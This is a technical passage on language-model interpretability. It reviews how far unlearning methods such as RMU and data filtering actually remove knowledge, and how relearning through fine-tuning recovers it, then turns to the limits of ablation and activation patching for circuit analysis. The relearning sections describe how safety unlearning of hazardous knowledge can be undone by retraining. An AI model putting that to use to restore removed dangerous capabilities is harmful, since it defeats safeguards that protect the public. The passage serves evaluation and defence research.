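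| Model and method | Erased | Retrained | Erased, with EMBER | Retrained, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 43 | 56 | 30 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 33 | 55 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 23 | 70 | 22 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 37 | 76 | 27 | 52 |

The RMU result on Llama is the most informative. With or without EMBER, the erased model scored slightly below chance, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference. After retraining, the scores were 23 points apart. General damage doesn't explain this, because the two versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

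Including the embeddings in unlearning therefore reduces how much knowledge retraining recovers, but doesn't prevent recovery entirely. The intact Llama model scored 59 points above guessing. Retraining brought back 45 of those points after RMU alone and 22 after RMU with EMBER. The best combination, EMBER with an MLP method based on a similar breakdown into shared directions, ended at 35 percent accuracy, or 10 points above guessing. It also lowered accuracy on related subjects from 92 to 76 percent.

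The improvement also does not show that the embeddings had stored the missing knowledge. As with editing facts at traced sites, an edit can work even if the model stores the information elsewhere. Every later layer depends on the embeddings, so editing them can stop the model from recognizing "Hogwarts" and looking up facts about it, even if all those facts are still in the MLP layers. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that their edits to English tokens would not suppress the concept when someone asks about it in another language. If the model could then answer, the knowledge must have remained outside the edited embeddings.

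### Whether relearning teaches or reveals

All these tests face the same objection as the fine-tuning of erased image generators, which is that retraining may teach a model the answers instead of revealing that it still had them. The objection is strongest when the experimenter retrains on the removed data. *BLADE* (2026), for example, reports that its new unlearning method works less well when the model trains on the unwanted data again, but a model that had never seen the data would also learn from it.

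Testing on independent facts avoids most of this problem. Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a model that had never learned any of the invented birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays was at most 31 percent, not far above guessing, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had no such control, and text about Harry Potter may contain clues to the answers even if it doesn't state them exactly. But they gave every model the same kind of text about each concept. Llama returned to 65 percent of its original accuracy after PISCES and to 103 percent after ELM. Unless PISCES also makes a model slower to learn, what the text taught the models can't account for this difference.

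When facts do depend on one another, the experimenter can give the same retraining to a reference model trained without them. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, did this with knowledge-graph embeddings, which are not transformers but store a vector for each person, place or thing and use the vectors to rank possible facts. They calculate

leakage = rise in the unlearned model's score on the forgotten facts − rise in the reference model's score

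If continued training raises the unlearned model's score by 0.30 and the reference model's by 0.10, only the difference of 0.20 counts as a failure to forget. The reference model recovered some facts by inferring them from the rest of the graph. A model trained with an existing unlearning method recovered far more, and on one graph the leakage was about as large as the amount the method had removed. Fazel and colleagues found that unlearning had also disturbed true facts about the same people and places. Repairing those facts moved the shared vectors back, which also restored the forgotten facts.

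*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models, retraining them on a tenth of the removed data. The reference model regained little throughout, while several unlearned models rebounded. One version of NPO stayed close to the reference, so unlearning did not always fail in this test.

A commenter on Roger's post objects that even if somebody could cut out exactly the knowledge of Harry Potter, the model might be left with a hole of the right shape, which a little retraining would fill. Roger replies that someone misusing the model could exploit such a hole too. Another reply uses independent facts, which the retraining did not cover and nobody could guess. If the shape of the hole lets the model state such a fact correctly, then the shape contains that fact.

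An unlearning method can appear to have removed knowledge when it has damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained little knowledge because their general behaviour had already collapsed. RMU did less damage to the rest of the model, and accuracy on questions about the knowledge it was meant to remove rose by 27 percentage points. Differences in starting accuracy can also distort comparisons, because a model that has forgotten less has less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where they have forgotten the same amount.

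Inspecting the weights would avoid retraining. Hong, Yu and colleagues propose checking which words a model's parameters promote in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, and argue that behavioural tests miss knowledge that remains in the parameters. In the comments on his post, Roger is wary of relying on such inspections when developers have optimized a method to pass them.

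### Keeping the knowledge out during training

Filtering the training data avoids the need to remove knowledge later, because the model never learns the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged about 8 percent of the documents in the main training data. In one version they removed every flagged document, and in another a classifier reviewed some of them. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities.

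The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Yet the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in their input, as it might in a document or a search result.

Developers also have to filter the data before an expensive training run, and the filter has to catch enough of the targeted material. Roger warns that a large model may guess forbidden facts from the remaining data, and that trials on smaller models may not show how well a filter will work.

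Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer can do better by also training against the removed text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data. In their method, every 50 ordinary training steps are followed by one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did:

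| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, relearning took about 20 times as long after gradient ascent during training as after filtering alone, and gradient ascent had little effect on general text. Even so, 2 million tokens is only about a hundredth of a percent of the tokens used in pretraining. Filtering looks much weaker here than in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, probably because the two experiments measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, whereas answering questions requires particular facts.

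These results also show why the speed of relearning is a poor measure of what the weights contain. The model trained against medical documents relearned far more slowly than the one that had never seen them. Slow relearning can mean that training has created an obstacle to relearning, and under Deeb and Roger's definition, that obstacle may itself contain information about the documents.

A developer could also let the model learn the unwanted material but confine it to chosen weights. In gradient routing, for instance, text on a chosen subject updates only one part of the network, which the developer can later delete. In the experiment with birthdays, training changed only the first half of the layers, so restoring those layers to their earlier values would have removed every birthday, whereas unlearning in the second half removed none.

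Pretraining is harder to control than that experiment. As with filtering, someone has to label the unwanted text, and training on any passage the labels miss can store the same knowledge in the rest of the network. Even after the chosen part is deleted, the model can still infer a missing fact from related facts stored elsewhere.

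## What an ablation with little effect can and cannot show

A model that stops giving an answer after unlearning may still contain it. Ablation invites the opposite mistake, because a model that still gives the right answer without a component may have been using that component all along. The reasoning behind this mistake usually runs as follows:

1. The ablation removed what component X contributes to the answer.
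2. The output did not change.
3. If X contributes to the answer, removing its contribution changes the output.
4. So X does not contribute to the answer.

The conclusion follows from the first three statements, so the argument fails only if one of them is false.

Whether statement 1 is true depends on the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that strongly affect its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them lowered the model's preference for the right option by 27 percent. Resample ablation, which gave them the values they take on other capital questions, changed almost nothing because these neurons have nearly the same values on every question. That result alone would support the conclusion that the neurons carry no information about the particular city, but not that the model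 can do without them.

Statement 2 is usually based on an average effect over many prompts. That average can be zero even if the ablation helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the rest.

Statement 3 can be false even if the ablation is perfect and the output stays the same on every prompt. If another component can take over X's function, removing X doesn't change the output, even though X performed that function in the intact model. Philosophers of causation knew of this problem long before neural networks were ablated. Mueller traces it to David Lewis, who held that one event depends causally on another if it would happen with the other and would not happen without it. Lewis later noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

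Without statement 3, we can conclude only that the model does not need X on the tested prompts while everything else is working. That may be all a developer needs to know before deleting X to make the model smaller. It does not justify deleting several such components at once, since a model may be able to lose either of two components but not both.

### AND circuits and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with two small circuits whose output depends on components A and B. In an AND circuit, the output is right only if both components have their clean activations, while in an OR circuit one clean activation is enough.

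| A | B | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Right | Right |
| Clean | Corrupted | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Clean | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |

Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run ("noising") moves the circuit from the top row to a middle row. The AND circuit then gives the wrong answer, so noising reveals both of its components, but the OR circuit still gives the right answer, so noising reveals neither of its components. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run ("denoising") moves the circuit from the bottom row to a middle row, which corrects the OR circuit's answer but not the AND circuit's.

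AND circuits arise when components build on one another. In an invented example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising reveals the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising reveals only the neuron, because restoring the head alone doesn't restore the prediction while "Peace" is still corrupted.

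Name movers and their backups are closer to an OR circuit, but only roughly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups usually restore less than the model lost. If they restore 70 percent, as in the middle layers of Chinchilla, the remaining 30 percent is often large enough to notice. Partial redundancy therefore makes a component look less important than it is, but an ablation is likely to miss the component only when the compensation is nearly complete. On the name task, the three smaller Pythia models did make up for the whole loss.

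### Overdetermination and preemption

The OR table does not show what each component contributes when both are intact. In the earlier rock-throwing example, Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's, which is a case of preemption. Mueller also discusses a version in which both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. This is overdetermination, because both throws are causes and either would have been enough. In both versions the bottle survives only if neither Suzy nor Billy throws, so removing one throw or both gives the same results in each version.

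To tell overdetermination from preemption in a network, an experimenter has to look at the components while the model is intact. Suppose a later neuron's output rises with its input and reaches its maximum when the input is 1. If components A and B each supply an input of 1 in the intact model, either alone would produce the full output, so this is overdetermination. If A supplies 1 and B supplies nothing until A is removed, this is preemption.

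Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination because an experimenter who knows the primary component can remove it and search again, as in conditional co-ablation. With overdetermination, ablating single components may not reveal any member of the group, so the experimenter has no known component to remove first. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each one has at least a small effect of its own.

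Ablating one component at a time can miss redundant components. Mueller argues that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so single ablations would systematically miss those kinds. Mueller proposes both ablating components when they are active and activating them when they are not, which corresponds to using both noising and denoising.

Denoising reveals both components of a simple OR circuit, but it can fail in a slightly larger one. Suppose the output is right only if component D and at least one of A and B are clean. Noising A alone doesn't change the output because B is still clean, and denoising A alone also has no effect because D is still corrupted. Only intervening on several components at once shows that A can affect the output.

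A component can also influence the computation without changing the final answer. Mueller discusses another philosophical example, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early component may trigger a later one that cancels the early one's effect on the output.

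Mueller therefore recommends measuring effects on internal components as well as on the output. Earlier researchers had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit, based on effects on the output, did not show where the feature came from. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences, and then to detectors of increasing sequences.

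### Natural and pure indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, has names for what noising and denoising measure. For a component M, a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and with Y for the output, usually a logit difference:

natural indirect effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with M corrupted)

pure indirect effect = Y(corrupted run with M clean) − Y(corrupted run)

Noising measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect, and denoising measures what they call the pure indirect effect. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that term for the effect that denoising measures.

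They prove that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. If the output is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the effects of component A are:

| Circuit | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect | Interaction |
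|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |

A negative interaction therefore means that A adds less when the rest of the model is intact. For name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, an interaction of −2.28 accounts for the gap described earlier between its large effect under denoising and small effect under noising. The head ranks first among the model's 144 heads by pure effect but twelfth by natural effect. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 by pure effect and between 15 and 128 by natural effect.

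Ranking heads by pure effect also fails to recover the whole circuit, because it misses heads that ranking by natural effect finds. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are among the top 26 by natural effect, but only one is among the top 26 by pure effect. These heads help detect that a name occurs twice. The corrupted sentences contain no repeated name, so restoring the heads there has almost no effect.

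The interaction would be zero if later layers just added up their inputs. It tends to grow with the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, so its size depends on the choice of prompts. On subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether a word is singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence used the same two names in swapped roles, and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, unrelated names gave a correlation of 0.15.

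The rankings can agree closely and still be wrong. With swapped names, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 when ranked by natural effect.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that the software Tracr compiles from short programs, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. Success on these models is therefore poor evidence that a method can handle redundancy.

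### Interactions between two components

When an experimenter corrupts A and B together, the loss need not equal the sum of the separate losses. With Y(A) for the output after corrupting A, and so on:

joint loss = loss from A + loss from B + pairwise term

pairwise term = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(neither) − Y(both)

In the OR circuit, the pairwise term is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. The separate losses are both 0, so the pairwise term accounts for the entire joint loss. In the toy example from the beginning, head A adds 3 to a logit, and head B adds 2.5 only when A is missing. The pairwise term is therefore 2.5 + 3 − 3 − 0 = 2.5. Adding the separate losses, 0.5 for A and 0 for B, gives the joint loss of 3. Measuring the pairwise term requires ablating both heads together.

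Redundancy makes the pairwise term positive, because each component matters more once the other is gone. In an AND circuit the term is negative (0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1), because once one component is corrupted, corrupting the other does no further harm. GPT-2 small shows both patterns, with a term of 0.26 for backup head 10.2 and the name movers, and a negative term for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name.

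Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint loss for a larger group contains such a term for every subset of two or more components. The 26-head name circuit has about 67 million of these subsets, too many to measure.

Patching one component at a time can miss an interaction entirely. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows how this happens when one component feeds another. Suppose B always copies A's value, both are 0 in the clean run, and the output contains the term A × (B − A). The term stays 0 when only A is patched, because B changes to match, and when only B is patched, because A is still 0.

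| Intervention | A | B | A × (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch A and hold B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the last intervention reveals the term. Connections in real models are less regular. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, patching a single component always showed at least some effect of the interactions that Kadu and colleagues considered. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as strong, in mean square, when they patched both components as when they patched only one.

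They also tested directly whether changing one head alters another head's effect. They measured how much a chosen change in a name mover's output affected the logit difference, both with an S-inhibition head intact and with its output replaced. Replacing the output typically changed the effect by only 2.62 percent, and the changes were also small when they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, so interactions between heads are not always large.

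However, the researchers set the name mover's output themselves, and S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing that output. The test therefore shows only that the later layers respond to a given output in much the same way. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### Patching and ablation without any interaction

Patching and ablation can disagree even if components simply add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score. Each component adds its value times a weight w. Let r be its value on the prompt under study and d its value on another prompt that leads to the other answer. Then

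change from patching = w × (d − r)

change from ablation = −w × r

The size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other. If d equals r, patching does nothing, but ablation can have a large effect, as with the neurons that barely vary between capital cities. The reverse can also happen, as in this version of Khemais's example. Three components each have a weight of 1, a value of −0.5 on the prompt under study and a value of 1 on the other prompt. The score is the weighted sum of their values plus a constant of 0.5.

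| Intervention | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Original |
| Patch one component | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Changed |
| Ablate one component | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Original |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | Changed |

Patching any one of the components is enough to change the answer, so an experimenter who only patched would call each one decisive. But the answer stays the same when any one of them is ablated, so an experimenter who only ablated would call each one dispensable.

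Nothing in this model repairs itself, so the disagreement between patching and ablation is not evidence of backups. It arises because patching moves a component by 1.5 and ablation by only 0.5, and the answer changes only if the score crosses zero. The theorem is therefore partly a reason not to compare interventions of different strength, as is the dose scale described earlier.

The additive model is also only an approximation, because ablating a head in a transformer changes the input of the MLP in the same layer. Khemais ran 39 ablations on small transformers trained on an artificial task and found that the additive model predicted the results less accurately when this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

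### Holding later components at their original values

If later components hide the effect of an ablation, an experimenter can stop them from responding. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from philosophical work on causation. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives whenever Suzy does not throw, so her throw makes a difference again.

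To apply this to a transformer, they corrupt a set of components M and keep a set of later components W at their values from the clean run:

score = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with M corrupted and W held)

In the toy example, holding head B at 0 makes the removal of head A cost 3 logits instead of 0.5, which is exactly A's direct effect. In GPT-2 small, holding later heads reversed the order of the name movers and their backups:

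| Heads | Later heads free to respond | Later heads held |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without this step, an experimenter would conclude that the backups matter five times as much as the name movers. The backups' score hardly falls when later heads cannot respond, which fits the earlier finding that some of them are also active in the intact model.

The new score describes a model whose backup heads cannot respond to the ablation. It better measures what the name movers do in the intact model, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of deleting them, because the real model's backup heads will respond.

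Holding later components at their original outputs also blocks the influence that an ablated component normally has through them. If an experimenter holds the name movers fixed, ablating the S-inhibition heads will seem to do little, because those heads act mainly through the name movers. The method can replace one false negative with another, depending on which components the experimenter holds.

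Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues usually did not know which components to hold fixed, so they averaged the score over many randomly chosen sets. They used this averaged score to train a method that searches for circuits, and judged each circuit by how well it performs the task on its own, how much performance the model loses without it, and how specific that loss is to the task. Holding every eligible later head fixed made the circuits worse on all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the loss more specific to the task but worsened the other two measures. The best general settings for each of the three models held nothing fixed.

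Scoring heads in groups, starting with large groups and gradually shrinking them, gave better circuits in all three models than scoring heads one at a time throughout training. Even so, with one general setting per model, the method's average results were almost the same as those from ordinary noising of single heads (0.65 against 0.64 for the loss of performance, and 0.59 for both when the circuit runs alone). Interactions between heads can badly distort a particular head's score without much affecting the average quality of a circuit.

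### Whether a task has only one circuit

Researchers often assume that a task has a single circuit and that components outside it are irrelevant. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the name task in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They trained a mask that keeps a small share of the connections between components and sets the rest to zero. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

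The resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of all those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. As the researchers found more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

They also found a circuit with only three connections. For each of the three, the search could find another good circuit without it.

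Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which become important after an ablation. They argue that several mechanisms coexist during normal operation. Their experiment is good evidence that different parts of the model can perform the task alone, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses all of them. A search over tens of thousands of connections may find a combination that works only when everything else is set to zero. The criterion is also easy to meet, because the model only has to prefer the right one of two names by any margin.

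Unlike the branches of an OR circuit, the two circuits do not compensate for each other's removal. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, slightly below chance, although more than 90 percent of the second circuit remained. Each circuit can perform the task alone, but the model fails if either is removed. This is partly because the search rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task. The result still shows that components that can perform a task alone may not do so when the rest of the model is running.

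Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a milder form of non-uniqueness. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from an earlier sequence, using five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and varying how common the tokens were in the training data. In the largest model, two circuits extracted with equally common tokens shared only 38 percent of their connections on average, compared with 37 percent when the tokens differed in frequency.

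These differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Connections that appeared in only one frequency group improved performance on the other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own group. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

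The Pythia circuits vary around a common core, whereas the GPT-2 circuits have almost nothing in common. The penalty for overlap probably explains part of this difference, since it pushed the search towards unusual solutions. Most of the Pythia evidence also comes from one artificial copying task, with a smaller test on subject-verb agreement.

Yavuz examined smaller groups of neurons exhaustively. One question refers to Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*, and its answer is "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model is asked only for the main character, which often changed the answer to "Simba". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

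Across similar questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of these 28, at least two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it. This happened more often when the model's preference for its original answer was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

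The two subsets are redundant for producing "Simba", since either is sufficient, as in an OR circuit. But the original answer, "Scar", depends on both, as in an AND circuit, because changing either one is enough to lose it. Part of the effect was general disruption, since values from unrelated questions also weakened the original answer.

If different circuits can perform the same task, a component's absence from one of them is weak evidence that the model does not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that even when removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour, this establishes only the effect of that removal on the tested prompts, not that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises. The table matches four common questions about a component, or the information in it, to suitable tests.

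| Question | Test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | Measure its direct effect in the intact model, or ablate it while holding later components at their original values | Influence that passes through later components, and how the real model would respond to the loss |
| Does the model need it? | Ablate it and let everything else respond, then repeat with suspected backups removed too | Contributions that unknown backups replace |
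| Is it enough? | Copy its clean activation into a corrupted run | Components that work only in combination, and whether the intact model uses the same route |
| Is the information gone? | Train linear and nonlinear probes on later layers, vary the prompts, and use relearning tests if the weights have changed | Information in a form or place that none of these tests reaches |
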